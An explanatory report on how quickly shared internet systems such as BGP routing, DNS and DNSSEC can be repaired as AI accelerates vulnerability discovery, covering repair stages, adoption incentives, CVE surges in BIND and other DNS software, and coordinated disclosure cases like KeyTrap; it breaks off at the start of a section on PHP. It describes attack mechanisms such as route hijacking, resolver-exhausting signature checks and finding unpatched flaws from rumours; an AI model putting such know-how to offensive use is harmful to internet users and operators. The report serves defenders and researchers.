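# How quickly shared internet infrastructure can be secured against weaknesses found by AI

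## Shared internet infrastructure and the stages of repair

The internet consists of about 74,000 separately run networks, according to the White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024). No company or government runs all of them. The networks work together because they share a few systems: one that routes traffic between them, one that looks up names, and one that lets a browser check which website it has reached. A weakness in any of these systems can affect almost everyone online, and AI systems now help find such weaknesses. How quickly people can repair them depends largely on how many parties have to act and what each gains by acting.

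### One visit to a website

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the site's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a DNS server that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider.

*Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026) describes the rest of the lookup. The resolver first checks its cache, the store of answers from earlier lookups. If the cache holds nothing useful for finding www.example.com, the resolver asks a root server, which has a list of the servers for each top-level domain, such as .com or .uk. The root server refers the resolver to the .com servers, which refer it to the servers for example.com, and these return the address. The resolver then keeps the answer for a period that the domain's operator sets. The guide recommends between 30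 minutes and a day for most data, so even a simple correction to a DNS record can take hours to reach everyone.

The browser's traffic now has to cross several networks to reach that address. Each is an autonomous system, which is a network or group of networks run by one operator and identified in routing by its own number. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. The network that hosts the website announces its block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour that uses the route may pass the announcement on with its own number added, so the announcement carries a list of the networks it has crossed.

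Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* gives a real example from the United States. Verizon Wireless announced a block of addresses from its autonomous system 22394 to another of its systems, 6167. System 6167 passed the announcement to Level 3, number 3356, which passed it to AT&T. AT&T thus received the path "3356, 6167, 22394" and could send traffic for those addresses back along it. A network that receives several routes to the same block chooses one by its own rules, which usually favour routes through paying customers and routes that cross fewer networks. A single router may receive announcements for more than a million blocks.

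Once the browser reaches a server, it has to establish that the server belongs to example.com. The server presents a certificate, issued beforehand by a certificate authority, that binds a domain name to a public key. Let's Encrypt is one such authority, and its *How It Works* explains that a web server normally has to prove it controls a domain before it can request a certificate. The browser checks that an authority it recognizes issued the certificate and then sets up an encrypted connection. If the check fails, the user may see a warning or an error page, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains for Chrome.

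A browser's maker decides which certificate authorities the browser recognizes by default. At Google, a group led by Chrome's security team makes that decision, according to Google's *how chrome root program keeps users safe* (2023). A browser maker can therefore set conditions that certificate authorities everywhere have to meet. Nobody has comparable power over BGP, where every network chooses its own routes and protections.

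### What RPKI and DNSSEC add

The engineers who designed BGP and DNS did not build authentication into them. BGP's specification has no mechanism to check whether an autonomous system is authorized to announce a block of addresses (Murphy, *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, 2006). An ordinary DNS query or answer is a single unsigned, unencrypted packet (Atkins and Austein, *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*, 2004). A false announcement or answer therefore looks much like a true one. *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of two autonomous systems that announce the same block, one of them wrongly. Networks closer to the false source send their traffic there, though most such incidents are accidents.

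Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a certificate system in which address holders sign statements about their addresses. In a route origin authorization (ROA), the holder states which autonomous system may announce a block of those addresses. Networks that use route origin validation check BGP announcements against ROAs and reject any announcements that conflict with them.

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS answers. A resolver that checks these signatures follows a chain of signed keys up through the parent zones, normally to a root key it already holds, and withholds any answer that fails the check. Each parent zone in the chain must contain a secure delegation, which lets resolvers verify the signed zone below it.

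DNSSEC does not hide what a user looks up. Route origin validation checks which network an announcement starts from, but not whether the rest of the path is plausible. Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a signed list of a network's providers, is meant to check the path, but NIST still classed it as emerging in its January 2025 draft.

Certificates partly fill the gap, because an impostor who receives misdirected traffic would normally lack a valid certificate for the site. But a certificate authority relies on DNS and BGP to check who controls a domain. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director reported growing evidence of attackers manipulating BGP to subvert DNS and web certificates. Repairing one system can therefore still leave users exposed through another.

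### Who has to act

Weaknesses need very different repairs. Sorting them by who must do the work helps in estimating how long a repair will take.

- An implementation bug is an error in one program. Its maintainers can write the fix alone, and only the operators who run that program need to install it.
- A protocol-level weakness lies in a shared specification, so every correct program has it. Often each supplier can still patch its own program, for instance by making it stricter about the messages it accepts or the work it agrees to do. The weakness then persists wherever a supplier has yet to release a patch.
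- A missing protection is a check that the original design never included. Software that performs the check may have existed for years, but many operators have to turn it on, and some have to publish signed data for others to check. RPKI and DNSSEC both supply protections of this sort.
- A weakened cryptographic algorithm no longer gives the security that its users assumed. Standards bodies have to specify a replacement and suppliers have to support it. Signers then need new keys, and they cannot safely drop the old ones until the parties that check signatures accept the new kind.

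The boundaries between these categories can shift during a repair. For example, a protocol-level weakness becomes more like a missing protection if the supplier's patch works only when the program at the other end of the connection also changes.

DNSSEC shows how many parties a change of cryptographic algorithm can involve. As of March 2026, nobody had specified how DNSSEC should use post-quantum cryptography, which rests on mathematical problems that researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve. Rose and colleagues therefore advised operators only to consider moving to it once a specification and tools exist. Replacing the key that anchors a domain's signatures also involves the parent zone, which a different organization may run.

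### Five stages of repair

Repair begins when someone discovers a weakness. That person may be a university researcher, a supplier's employee, a criminal or someone directing an AI system, and nobody controls when a second person will find the same weakness.

The next stage is private coordination, if the finder chooses it. The finder tells suppliers about the weakness privately so that fixes are ready when the details are published. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. The finder and the suppliers control this stage together, sometimes with help from a coordinating organization, and either side can end it early by publishing.

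Suppliers control the released fix, which they commonly publish alongside a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. To fix missing protections and weakened algorithms, they usually need a new standard first, typically from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers from suppliers and operators write internet protocols. Suppliers also have influence there. APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022), an opinion article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, recounts that router makers in the IETF opposed further changes to BGP because the changes would cost them money and bring in no extra revenue. As a result, the people designing routing security had to distribute their signed data outside BGP.

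A supplier can publish a fix and urge operators to apply it, but each operator decides when to install it unless the supplier runs the service or can update it remotely. For an implementation bug, installation nearly completes the repair, since the faulty code disappears as operators replace it.

Other repairs need one more stage, in which the receiving parties choose to stop accepting the old behaviour. Browsers can reject old certificates, resolvers can stop accepting an old algorithm, and networks can discard routes that fail a check. This stage matters because signatures identify valid data but not false data. Route origin validation, for example, classifies announcements as valid, invalid or "not found", which means that no ROA covers the address block. Networks still accept "not found" routes because rejecting them would cut off every address holder who has not signed a ROA.

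DNSSEC's designers made a similar choice at their first organized meeting, in November 1993, when they listed coexistence with unsigned DNS as a requirement. Early adopters could therefore join without breaking anything, but no one else had to change.

When a protection is missing, most of the delay comes in the late stages of repair. By 2024, engineers had been raising concerns about BGP's basic vulnerabilities for more than 25 years. Finding these vulnerabilities sooner would have saved little time, because the slow part was persuading thousands of operators to act.

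### Why operators wait

As soon as an operator adds a protection, it takes up staff time and creates a risk of mistakes. Atkins and Austein reported that in early DNSSEC trials, trivial configuration errors or expired keys could cause serious problems for resolvers that check signatures, a risk operators can avoid by leaving their domains unsigned.

Filtering route announcements often benefits networks other than the one that does it. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, under orders to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad through PCCW, a large international carrier. Within minutes, two-thirds or more of the internet had switched to the false route, and requests for YouTube went to Pakistan. PCCW could have prevented this by filtering its customer's announcements. The same filters at YouTube or the other affected networks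 would not have stopped it. Goldberg calls these incentives lopsided because the network that does the work of filtering mainly protects other networks from its own customers.

Other protections do little until many operators have adopted them. BGPsec, a protocol that signs every step of a route's path, loses its assurance as soon as an announcement crosses a network that does not use it. The APNIC article concludes that the benefit to an individual adopter arrives "when the last operator adopts this technology, not the first". It describes secure routing as close to a public good, which customers cannot see and so will not pay extra for. Websites and applications also have little reason to pay, because they already protect themselves with certificates and encryption and would still need both if routing were secure.

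Sources disagree about how far this argument extends to RPKI. Goldberg thought in 2014 that RPKI's incentives were better, because an address holder can publish ROAs to protect its own routes and a network can reject invalid routes to protect its own traffic. The APNIC article counters that checking only a route's origin is easy to get around. *A path forward*, a research paper on routing security, also attributes RPKI's limited deployment to misaligned incentives for internet providers and their customers.

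The record supports neither side fully. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 60% of address blocks had a ROA by December 2025. That is far more than one would expect if only the last adopter gained, but it is slow progress after well over a decade if adoption was plainly worth the effort. Each half of the system also still depends on the other, since a ROA protects its holder only where other networks check it. DNSSEC likewise achieves little unless domain owners sign their domains and resolvers check the signatures.

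### What an adoption figure counts

Published figures on repair and adoption can differ widely because researchers count different things, such as servers or users. For example, one resolver might have 910 users and nine others 10 users each. If only the large one installs a fix, 10% of servers and 91% of users have it. If only the nine small ones install it, the figures are 90% and 9%.

Müller-Brus and colleagues found real gaps of this size among the repositories that distribute RPKI data. Each repository offers its data through two types of server. Of the 90 repositories they examined, 22 (24%) had DNSSEC signatures on the addresses of both servers. Weighted by the amount of ROA data served, the signed share was 52% for one type of server and 92% for the other. Most of that difference came from a single registry, whose outside hosting company did not support DNSSEC in that setup. The count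 of repositories is debatable, since Amazon Web Services hosted 26 of the 90 and ran them all in the same way.

Counting networks or domains gives the same weight to a small company as to a national carrier, or to a forgotten personal page as to a bank. A complete count of domains is also impossible because many DNS operators do not let outsiders list their domain names. Counting queries gives popular names more weight, but caching distorts the result because a resolver that already holds an answer does not send a new query to the domain's servers.

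Counting the users protected by DNSSEC requires an experiment, and APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) describes one that the registry's research group has run daily since 2014. It uses online advertisements that appear 15 to 20 million times a day. A script in each advertisement makes the browser try to fetch two items, one under a name with a valid DNSSEC signature and the other under a name with a deliberately broken one. If the browser retrieves only the first item, and the server logs show requests for the signing keys, the researchers count that user as protected. They then weight the results by each country's number of internet users, because the advertisements don't reach all countries evenly.

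The test also detects users who lack protection even though they have a resolver that validates signatures, which a survey of resolvers would miss. Many devices have several resolvers, and when one rejects a bad signature, the device tries the next. If any of them skips the check, the device may accept the false answer.

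## How fast AI finds weaknesses in internet software and protocols

Large language models can read a program's source code and point out places where it might fail. Discovery, the first stage of repair, now takes much less work as a result. Maintainers of DNS software have published unusually detailed figures on the effect. The fullest are for BIND, a widely used program that can work as a resolver or answer queries about an operator's own domains. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit organization, maintains BIND.

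### Reports to BIND's maintainers

In December 2025 a bounty programme for BIND opened on YesWeHack, a platform that pays people who report genuine flaws. A European Commission project funded the programme. ISC's *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) shows that by April the maintainers had accepted 8 of 150 reports, were still investigating 8 and had dismissed 134, or 89%. ISC estimated that it had received about as many reports in three months as it normally would in ten years, and it paused the programme to catch up.

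The valid share was therefore between 5% and 11%, depending on the eight undecided reports. ISC regards this as a decent benchmark, because the platform has fairly strict rules and the reporters want the bounty. But it doesn't measure how often AI models are wrong, because ISC did not publish how many of the reporters used AI, and it found that surprisingly few of those who did had tested their claims on a running copy of BIND. ISC thinks this test would have prevented most of the false reports. Some of the 89% that were invalid therefore came from careless reporting, and a careful team with the same model could do much better.

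False reports slow repairs because somebody has to read each one. On 15 April, ISC's queue of possible vulnerabilities held 53 confidential issues. BIND's maintainers had opened 15 of them, which had been waiting an average of 25 months. ISC thought these 15 were fairly likely to be real because experts had raised them, but its staff struggled to find time for them.

ISC also uses AI to look for flaws in BIND. In May, ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) reported that staff were sorting reports, including findings from ISC's own AI analysis, at more than ten times the historic rate. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), a presentation that month by maintainers of several DNS programs, listed 20 outside reports and 500 internal findings that ISC still had to examine. Most of the backlog was therefore internal, and pausing a bounty programme would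 not shrink it. Nobody has published what share of the internal findings is valid, but if only 5% were, they would yield 25 flaws, about three times as many as ISC published in all of 2025.

### From a report to an exploitable flaw

The most common error in ISC's examples of bad reports is a false statement about the code. One report, marked high severity, concerned code that BIND never runs. Other reports describe the code correctly but overlook a safeguard elsewhere in the program, such as a limit on memory use or a setting that leaves the feature off by default.

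Some real defects are of no use to an attacker. For example, BIND can freeze while loading its settings if they contain certain nested lists, but only the server's administrator can write those lists. ISC also received reports about test tools that never run on a live server, and about DNS working as designed.

A finding matters for security only if it is true, an attacker can reach the faulty code, and the result does some harm. The apparent speed of AI depends on which of these tests a count applies:

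- **Reports received.** Ten years' worth in three months is 40 times the usual rate.
- **Reports accepted.** The programme produced eight valid reports in three to four months. ISC has published six or seven BIND vulnerabilities a year on average since 1999, so this one source was running at roughly four times the historic pace for all sources.
- **Flaws that attackers have used.** In September 2026 ISC fixed 14 BIND vulnerabilities at once, and it reported no active exploits of them, according to The Hacker News' *BIND 9 Update Fixes 14 Flaws, Including an Unauthenticated Crash Over DNS-over-HTTPS* (2026).

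The number of reports is a good measure of the maintainers' workload, which determines how soon they get to the real flaws, but the number of accepted reports is a better measure of the risk to users. The absence of known exploits is encouraging but weaker evidence, because ISC can only report attacks that somebody has noticed, and it published its statement with the fixes, before attackers had much time to study them.

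### CVEs in DNS software

The rise has been similar for BIND's competitors. Špaček and colleagues gave counts for BIND, Unbound (a resolver from the Dutch organization NLnet Labs), and PowerDNS together with its companion program dnsdist. The table compares all of 2025 with 2026 up to about 20 May. Its last column scales the 2026 figure up to a full year.

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 to about 20 May | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
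|---|---|---|---|
| BIND | 8 | 11 | about 4 times |
| Unbound | 3 | 11 | about 10 times |
| PowerDNS and dnsdist | 8 | 30 | about 10 times |

The multiples based on small counts are unreliable, especially Unbound's, which is based on only three CVEs in 2025. BIND's baseline was also a little low. ISC's *BIND 9 Software Vulnerability Matrix* lists 11 CVEs for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 11 for 2024, so by late May 2026 BIND had reached the total for an ordinary full year. Under 10% of BIND's reports and about 5% of PowerDNS's were valid.

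The pace then increased. ISC (2026) published at least four more BIND CVEs on 22 July. The batch of 14 followed in mid-September. Those vulnerabilities could lead to false entries in a resolver's cache or to denial of service, in which a server slows down or stops answering (Arghire, 2026, *ISC Patches 14 Vulnerabilities in BIND 9 Security Update*). ISC fixed another four on 21 October. That brings the year's total to at least 33, about as many as ISC would publish in five years at its long-run average.

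A change of policy could explain part of this, since ISC warned in May that it might begin to issue CVEs for more medium-severity flaws. But the number of high-severity flaws also rose. *BIND 9の脆弱性* (面, 2026), a post on a Japanese security blog, lists seven of September's 14 flaws as high severity, and 面's October post gives the same rating to all four in the next batch. ISC therefore published 11 high-severity flaws in five weeks, more than its total across all severity levels in 2025.

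AI's share of the surge in reports is harder to establish. ISC blames language models for the surge, but its advisories credit people or "internal testing" without naming the tools they used.

### Weaknesses in protocols

ISC notes that outside researchers have often brought it weaknesses in the DNS protocol as well as bugs in BIND. AI can help find both. The clearest evidence on protocols comes from *LAPRAD*, a study by Aygun, Afek and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and Tel Aviv University, which appeared at a networking conference in May 2025. *LAPRAD* investigated whether someone with some knowledge of DNS could use a language model to find denial-of-service weaknesses in the protocol. Earlier systematic searches of DNS relied on mathematical models, which take a lot of manual work and cover only part of a protocol spread over 297 standards documents.

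Their method has three stages. First, a researcher shows the model a known weakness, asks for ideas about similar ones, then picks an idea and has the model develop it over several rounds. Next, a second AI system prepares the test configuration and corrects any errors in it. Finally, the researcher runs the test on real DNS software in a closed environment. The team used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-o1 for discovery and GPT-4o for simpler tasks.

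The method revealed three new weaknesses, all involving DNSSEC. The researchers confirmed that they affected the then-latest versions of major resolvers, including BIND, Unbound and Knot. The worst cut the number of queries a resolver could handle to as little as 6% of normal. All three also bypassed patches that suppliers had recently issued for a related weakness. Fixing one protocol-level weakness can evidently leave closely related ones exploitable, and a model that has processed the standards can help researchers decide where to look for them.

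Aygun and colleagues also tried the method on two weaknesses that other researchers had published after the models' training data ended in October 2023, and it led to both. This is a useful check that the models were not just repeating something they had read, but it is less convincing than the new discoveries because the researchers already knew the answers. They chose which ideas to pursue, so they could have steered the conversation towards those answers without meaning to.

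Each of the five weaknesses took between two and seven prompts in the first stage. The model produced between 5 and 22 ideas per weakness, most of which the researchers set aside. These figures understate the work involved because they leave out the time people spent judging ideas and running tests. They also cover only the conversations that succeeded, so they give no success rate.

When the researchers asked the model which standards one idea was based on, it gave the right document numbers but made up the quotations. It found the relevant sentences once they gave it the document's full text. As with the BIND reports, the output became trustworthy after someone had checked it against the actual software or document.

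The team's proposed repairs did not require a new standard, so each supplier could patch the three weaknesses alone by setting stricter default limits on what a resolver accepts. To find limits that ordinary domains would not reach, the team examined 9,336 signed domains among the 100,000 most popular.

LAPRAD shows that AI could help experts find protocol-level weaknesses even with models that are now about two years old, but it does not establish the rate at which AI finds them. No maintainer publishes a running count of protocol-level findings comparable to BIND's figures, and such findings are so rare that a few more or fewer in a year would be little evidence of a trend.

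### The count for all software

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had cited a projection of only 96,000 for the whole year.

Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The report, published on 30 September, is the fullest public analysis of AI's part in the increase. The group tried to identify which vulnerabilities AI had found. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that 50% of the flaws AI had probably found would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of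 other flaws.

Google rated 58% of the probable AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the remaining vulnerabilities. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so the AI finds were more serious on average but no more likely to be rated above medium.

Google warned against treating this as a measure of AI's abilities. Researchers tend to point AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning software at random, which alone would produce more serious finds. Public records also don't identify many AI discoveries as such, because finders do not have to reveal their methods. Some flaws in the comparison group may therefore also be AI finds, and the true difference could be larger or smaller than Google measured.

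Attackers have exploited few of the vulnerabilities found with AI. In an analysis of the first half of 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). Garrity considers AI discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", The Next Web reports.

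The two analyses differ on how fast exploitation is growing. Greig's news report *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. VulnCheck found a rise of only 10% over the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. Part of the gap comes from their different periods, since Google's includes July and August. They also define exploitation differently. VulnCheck counted about 200 vulnerabilities that attackers had used within 31 days of publication, which is already more than Google's total.

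Google attributes most of the growth to attacks on flaws that suppliers had already disclosed and patched. An AI agent found one such flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. This case suggests that the danger from AI discovery depends heavily on how quickly users install the fix. Google calls the case an early indicator and not yet a trend.

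### What a CVE count leaves out

A CVE marks the publication of a flaw, which can come long after its discovery. Under Project Glasswing, a programme in which software makers use Anthropic's AI to look for flaws, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings. Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, about half of one percent. Many of the other findings may still be awaiting confirmation or a fix, and some may be minor bugs that no one will ever list, so the low share doesn't show that they were false alarms.

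The count also gives every flaw the same weight. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that some recent updates contained up to 1,000 fixes, but defenders can't tell from that number which flaws an attacker could use. Severity scores help only partly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether their own systems are exposed to it, and how much an attack would harm them.

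The distortion is worse for shared infrastructure. KeyTrap, one of the two published weaknesses in the LAPRAD study, is a flaw in DNSSEC itself and affected resolvers from many suppliers. In BIND's list, it is a single line dated February 2024, next to bugs that exist only in BIND. Missing protections, such as the origin checks that BGP lacks, do not appear in such lists.

The global total also doesn't closely track disclosures in the software that runs the internet. According to Google, many of 2026's disclosures came from a few suppliers, including the home router maker Totolink and the business software company Oracle. By October, BIND already had more than four times as many CVEs as in all of 2025, so disclosures in DNS software have risen faster than in software as a whole. An estimate of DNS maintainers' workload based on the global total would therefore have been too low.

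### Will the flood end?

ISC calls the surge "a temporary flood". It planned to review its handling of vulnerabilities at the end of 2026 and hoped to return to its normal release schedule in the first quarter of 2027. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects "a couple years" in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Prince said in October that Cloudflare already knew of other severe flaws in critical software that were not yet public.

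Others have since taken both sides. Hendrix and Faler list a report of 9 November that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. Five days later, a British newspaper quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, as predicting that the worst was still a few months away. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks and Anthropic sells the models that find flaws, so both have a commercial interest in their forecasts. ISC has a reason to reassure its users, but in April it told them to expect a record number of security releases in 2026 and 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a flood that ends in early 2027.

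The disagreement is largely about whether old code runs out of bugs. BIND's history suggests that it does so slowly, if at all. ISC has published 186 BIND vulnerabilities since 1999, and the count for each year from 2022 to 2025 was above the long-run average, despite more than two decades of repairs.

In a simple model, whether AI can change this depends on how many flaws remain. The model assumes that the number of flaws found each year is proportional to the number remaining, and that people now find 40 a year in BIND, roughly the pace of 2026. The rate will then halve in about three and a half years if 200 flaws remain, or about 17 years if 1,000 do. For it to fall back to six or seven within a year, only about 22 flaws could be left. That would be surprisingly few for a program whose maintainers had 500 internal findings to sort in May.

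Developers also add new flaws, which the model leaves out. Of the 11 BIND CVEs on ISC's list that were published up to 20 May 2026, five affected only the 9.20 branch, first released in July 2024, and not the older 9.18 branch, so nearly half of the flaws came with newer code. ISC has postponed its next stable branch to concentrate on repairs, which should slow the addition of new flaws, but it is still developing new features.

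Better models can also enlarge the pool by finding flaws that earlier tools and human readers missed. One of October's BIND flaws, described in ISC's *CVE-2026-94300* (2026), affected versions back to 9.11.0, which came out in 2016, so people had been able to read the flawed code for ten years.

However, ISC's testers and Dave Aitel of OpenAI found this same flaw independently, which may be a sign that undiscovered flaws are running low. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams each find 20 flaws and have 10 in common, the estimated total is 40, but if they have only one in common, it is 400. Frequent overlaps would therefore suggest that undiscovered flaws are running low. One overlap is not enough to show this, and teams that use similar models may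 keep finding the same easy flaws while harder ones remain.

BIND showed no sign of a peak by late October. ISC published at least 22 CVEs in the five months after 20 May, twice as many as in the nearly five months before. The global figures show no peak either. TechSpot reported on 25 October that, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation's count, 3% of all software vulnerabilities ever recorded dated from that month and nearly a quarter from 2026. With about 100,000 CVEs in the year, these shares imply roughly 12,000 for October, which was not yet over, compared with 10,740 for all of August. Torvalds may still be right about Linux, because projects that began searching earlier could also finish earlier, and because publication lags behind discovery.

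False reports could subside much sooner than real flaws. ISC said in April that it might stop accepting reports without a working test that reproduces the problem, which would remove most of the bad ones with little downside. No similar rule would reduce the number of real flaws, which falls only as maintainers fix them. For real flaws, the evidence from BIND fits Prince's estimate of a couple of years better than a return to normal in early 2027.

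## From a private report to a released fix

Once someone has confirmed a flaw, the software's maintainers need time to write and test a fix, and they usually want to finish before attackers learn of the flaw. If the flaw is in one program, the finder and the maintainers can arrange this between themselves. This is harder when several suppliers share a weakness, because the first to publish a fix also gives attackers a clue about the others' products.

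### How suppliers agree on a date

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private message to the maintainers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises people who maintain software in PHP, a web programming language, to reply quickly even if they have nothing substantial to say yet. They can offer a date for a first assessment, as long as they can meet it. GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or a publication date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on the timing themselves. By custom, many finders allow 90 days before publishing.

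When a weakness affects several suppliers, the finder also has to decide whom to tell. Any supplier left out will have unprotected users on the day of publication, but each extra person told could leak the weakness. For example, if each of 31 people had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 27%. The group may still include operators of very large services, because an early fix there protects many users at once.

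The group then needs to agree on a release date that its slower members can meet. Meanwhile, the finder can supply a test that reproduces the problem, and the suppliers can run it against their draft patches. On the agreed day, the suppliers release fixed versions with a CVE and a notice listing the versions operators need to replace. The finder may publish the technical details then or later.

### KeyTrap and its failed patches

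KeyTrap is a weakness in DNSSEC that let an attacker keep a resolver so busy checking signatures that it stopped answering users. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) found it in all the signature-checking DNS software and public DNS services examined. BIND was the worst affected and could stall for 16 hours. At the time, about 31% of web users worldwide relied on resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures.

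The weakness comes from a DNSSEC design choice meant to prevent one bad key from making a website unreachable. A domain owner sometimes publishes several keys and signatures at once, for instance while replacing an old key, and some may be out of date or wrong. From 1999 the specification therefore required resolvers to try every key that might match before rejecting an answer, and a 2013 document encouraged them to try every signature too. Neither document set a firm limit on how much work this could involve.

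BIND had contained the flaw since 2000 and Unbound since 2007. Some engineers had worried about part of the problem, and a student project had looked for a way to exploit it. But nobody had demonstrated an attack, so suppliers did not issue patches.

The researchers reported KeyTrap on 2 November 2023. A closed group of 31 people coordinated the response over a private channel at DNS-OARC, an organization for people who run and study DNS. The group included makers of DNS software, operators of DNS and cloud services, and experts from the IETF. The researchers set up a shared test environment so that developers didn't have to build their own to check each draft patch. In December the weakness received a single CVE for the whole industry. Suppliers scheduled their releases for late January and early February, and the operators of large public resolvers installed patches before those releases.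 The details became public in February 2024, roughly 100 days after the first report.

Much of that time went into patches that proved inadequate. The developers wanted small changes, which are quicker to test and less likely to break something else. They first limited the number of failed signature checks a resolver would tolerate, but the researchers showed that an attacker could still overload it. BIND's developers then made their program give up after a single failure, which stopped the original attack but not a related one. Akamai, a company that runs DNS and content delivery services, limited a second kind of work, but the researchers got around that too. Akamai's next version was the first to withstand every variant the researchers tried. Some of the draft patches also had bugs. One limit in Knot did not work as intended, and one patched version of BIND crashed after about 70 seconds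 of testing.

The standard requires a resolver to try every matching key, so any effective patch had to break it by setting a fixed limit on attempts. The developers needed limits low enough to stop the attack but high enough that ordinary domains would never reach them. In a list of the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two with keys that a resolver could confuse with each other, and neither had more than two such keys. A limit of four therefore seemed safe.

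Even with the final patches, an attacker can still cause some extra load. APNIC's *KeyTrap algorithmic complexity attacks exploit fundamental design flaw in DNSSEC* (2024), an article by one of the researchers, describes a trade-off between security and availability. A stricter limit stops more attacks but may reject the answers of an unusual but honest domain. The researchers think a complete fix would require revising the DNSSEC standard, which would take far longer than an embargo can last.

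### Router suppliers respond unevenly

All the suppliers affected by KeyTrap issued patches. Suppliers' responses to a set of BGP flaws published in August 2023 were much more mixed, although these flaws also affected several suppliers and could disrupt traffic far away.

The flaws concern how routers handle errors. BGP announcements can carry optional information, and a router that doesn't understand it may pass it on unchanged. In June 2023 a small Brazilian network announced a route with information that some Juniper routers could not process. Those routers closed their connections to the neighbours that had sent the route, which interrupted traffic thousands of miles from Brazil. An existing standard describes a safer response, which is to discard the faulty route and keep the connection open.

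benjojo (2023), in *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling*, describes what happened when the researcher, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools, tested other routing software in isolation and reported similar faults to its suppliers.

| Supplier | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Fixed its routing program very quickly |
| Juniper | Told customers to turn on a protective setting, with a software correction to follow |
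| Nokia | Told customers to turn on a protective setting, with no known plan to change the software |
| FRR, a free program that several other products include | Acknowledged the report and then went quiet, but released a patch after publication |
| Extreme Networks | Declined to treat the fault as a vulnerability |

Extreme argued that engineers had documented this danger since the early 2000s and that customers who went without the safer standard had done so knowingly. The danger had indeed been known for years, but Extreme's products did not yet support the safer standard, and benjojo knew of no setting that would protect their users until they did.

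Some suppliers were also slow to tell customers about settings that already existed. One issued a notice only after benjojo began warning large carriers directly. These warnings led several national internet providers, a large content delivery network and two of the biggest international carriers to change their settings. benjojo concluded that contacting router suppliers "is not an effective solution", and that the real choice for someone who finds a flaw is between sending fruitless emails for 90 days and publishing immediately.

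This is one person's experience with five suppliers, and OpenBSD's response shows that it doesn't hold for all of them. But the contrast with KeyTrap suggests why private reporting sometimes fails. The DNS developers worked in one group, could see each other's progress, and didn't want to be the only ones without a patch on publication day. The router suppliers, none of which paid bounties for reports, each dealt separately with a self-employed researcher who had little to offer or threaten them with except publication.

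### When a rumour is enough

An embargo works only while outsiders would need a long time to find the flaw themselves. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described using AI agents to quickly find a security flaw before its patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The software developer Simon Willison commented that finding flaws this quickly appears incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes.

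A rumour helps because it removes most of the search. An agent examining a whole program has to consider thousands of places where something might go wrong, but if it knows which feature is at fault, it may have only a few to check. Other hints that used to be fairly harmless, such as an unexplained change to one file, help in the same way.

Madhavapeddy's account describes a single success by an expert, so it doesn't show how often agents fail when they start from a rumour. An attacker who knows less about the software might also struggle to tell a real flaw from a plausible but mistaken one. A leak two months later, involving much more widely used software, had a less clear result.

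### The PHP emergency

PHP runs on more than 70% of websites by some estimates. It isn't part of the routing or naming system, but its maintainers have published an unusually full account of an embargo in which AI helped find two flaws and prepare for the release. The flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server.

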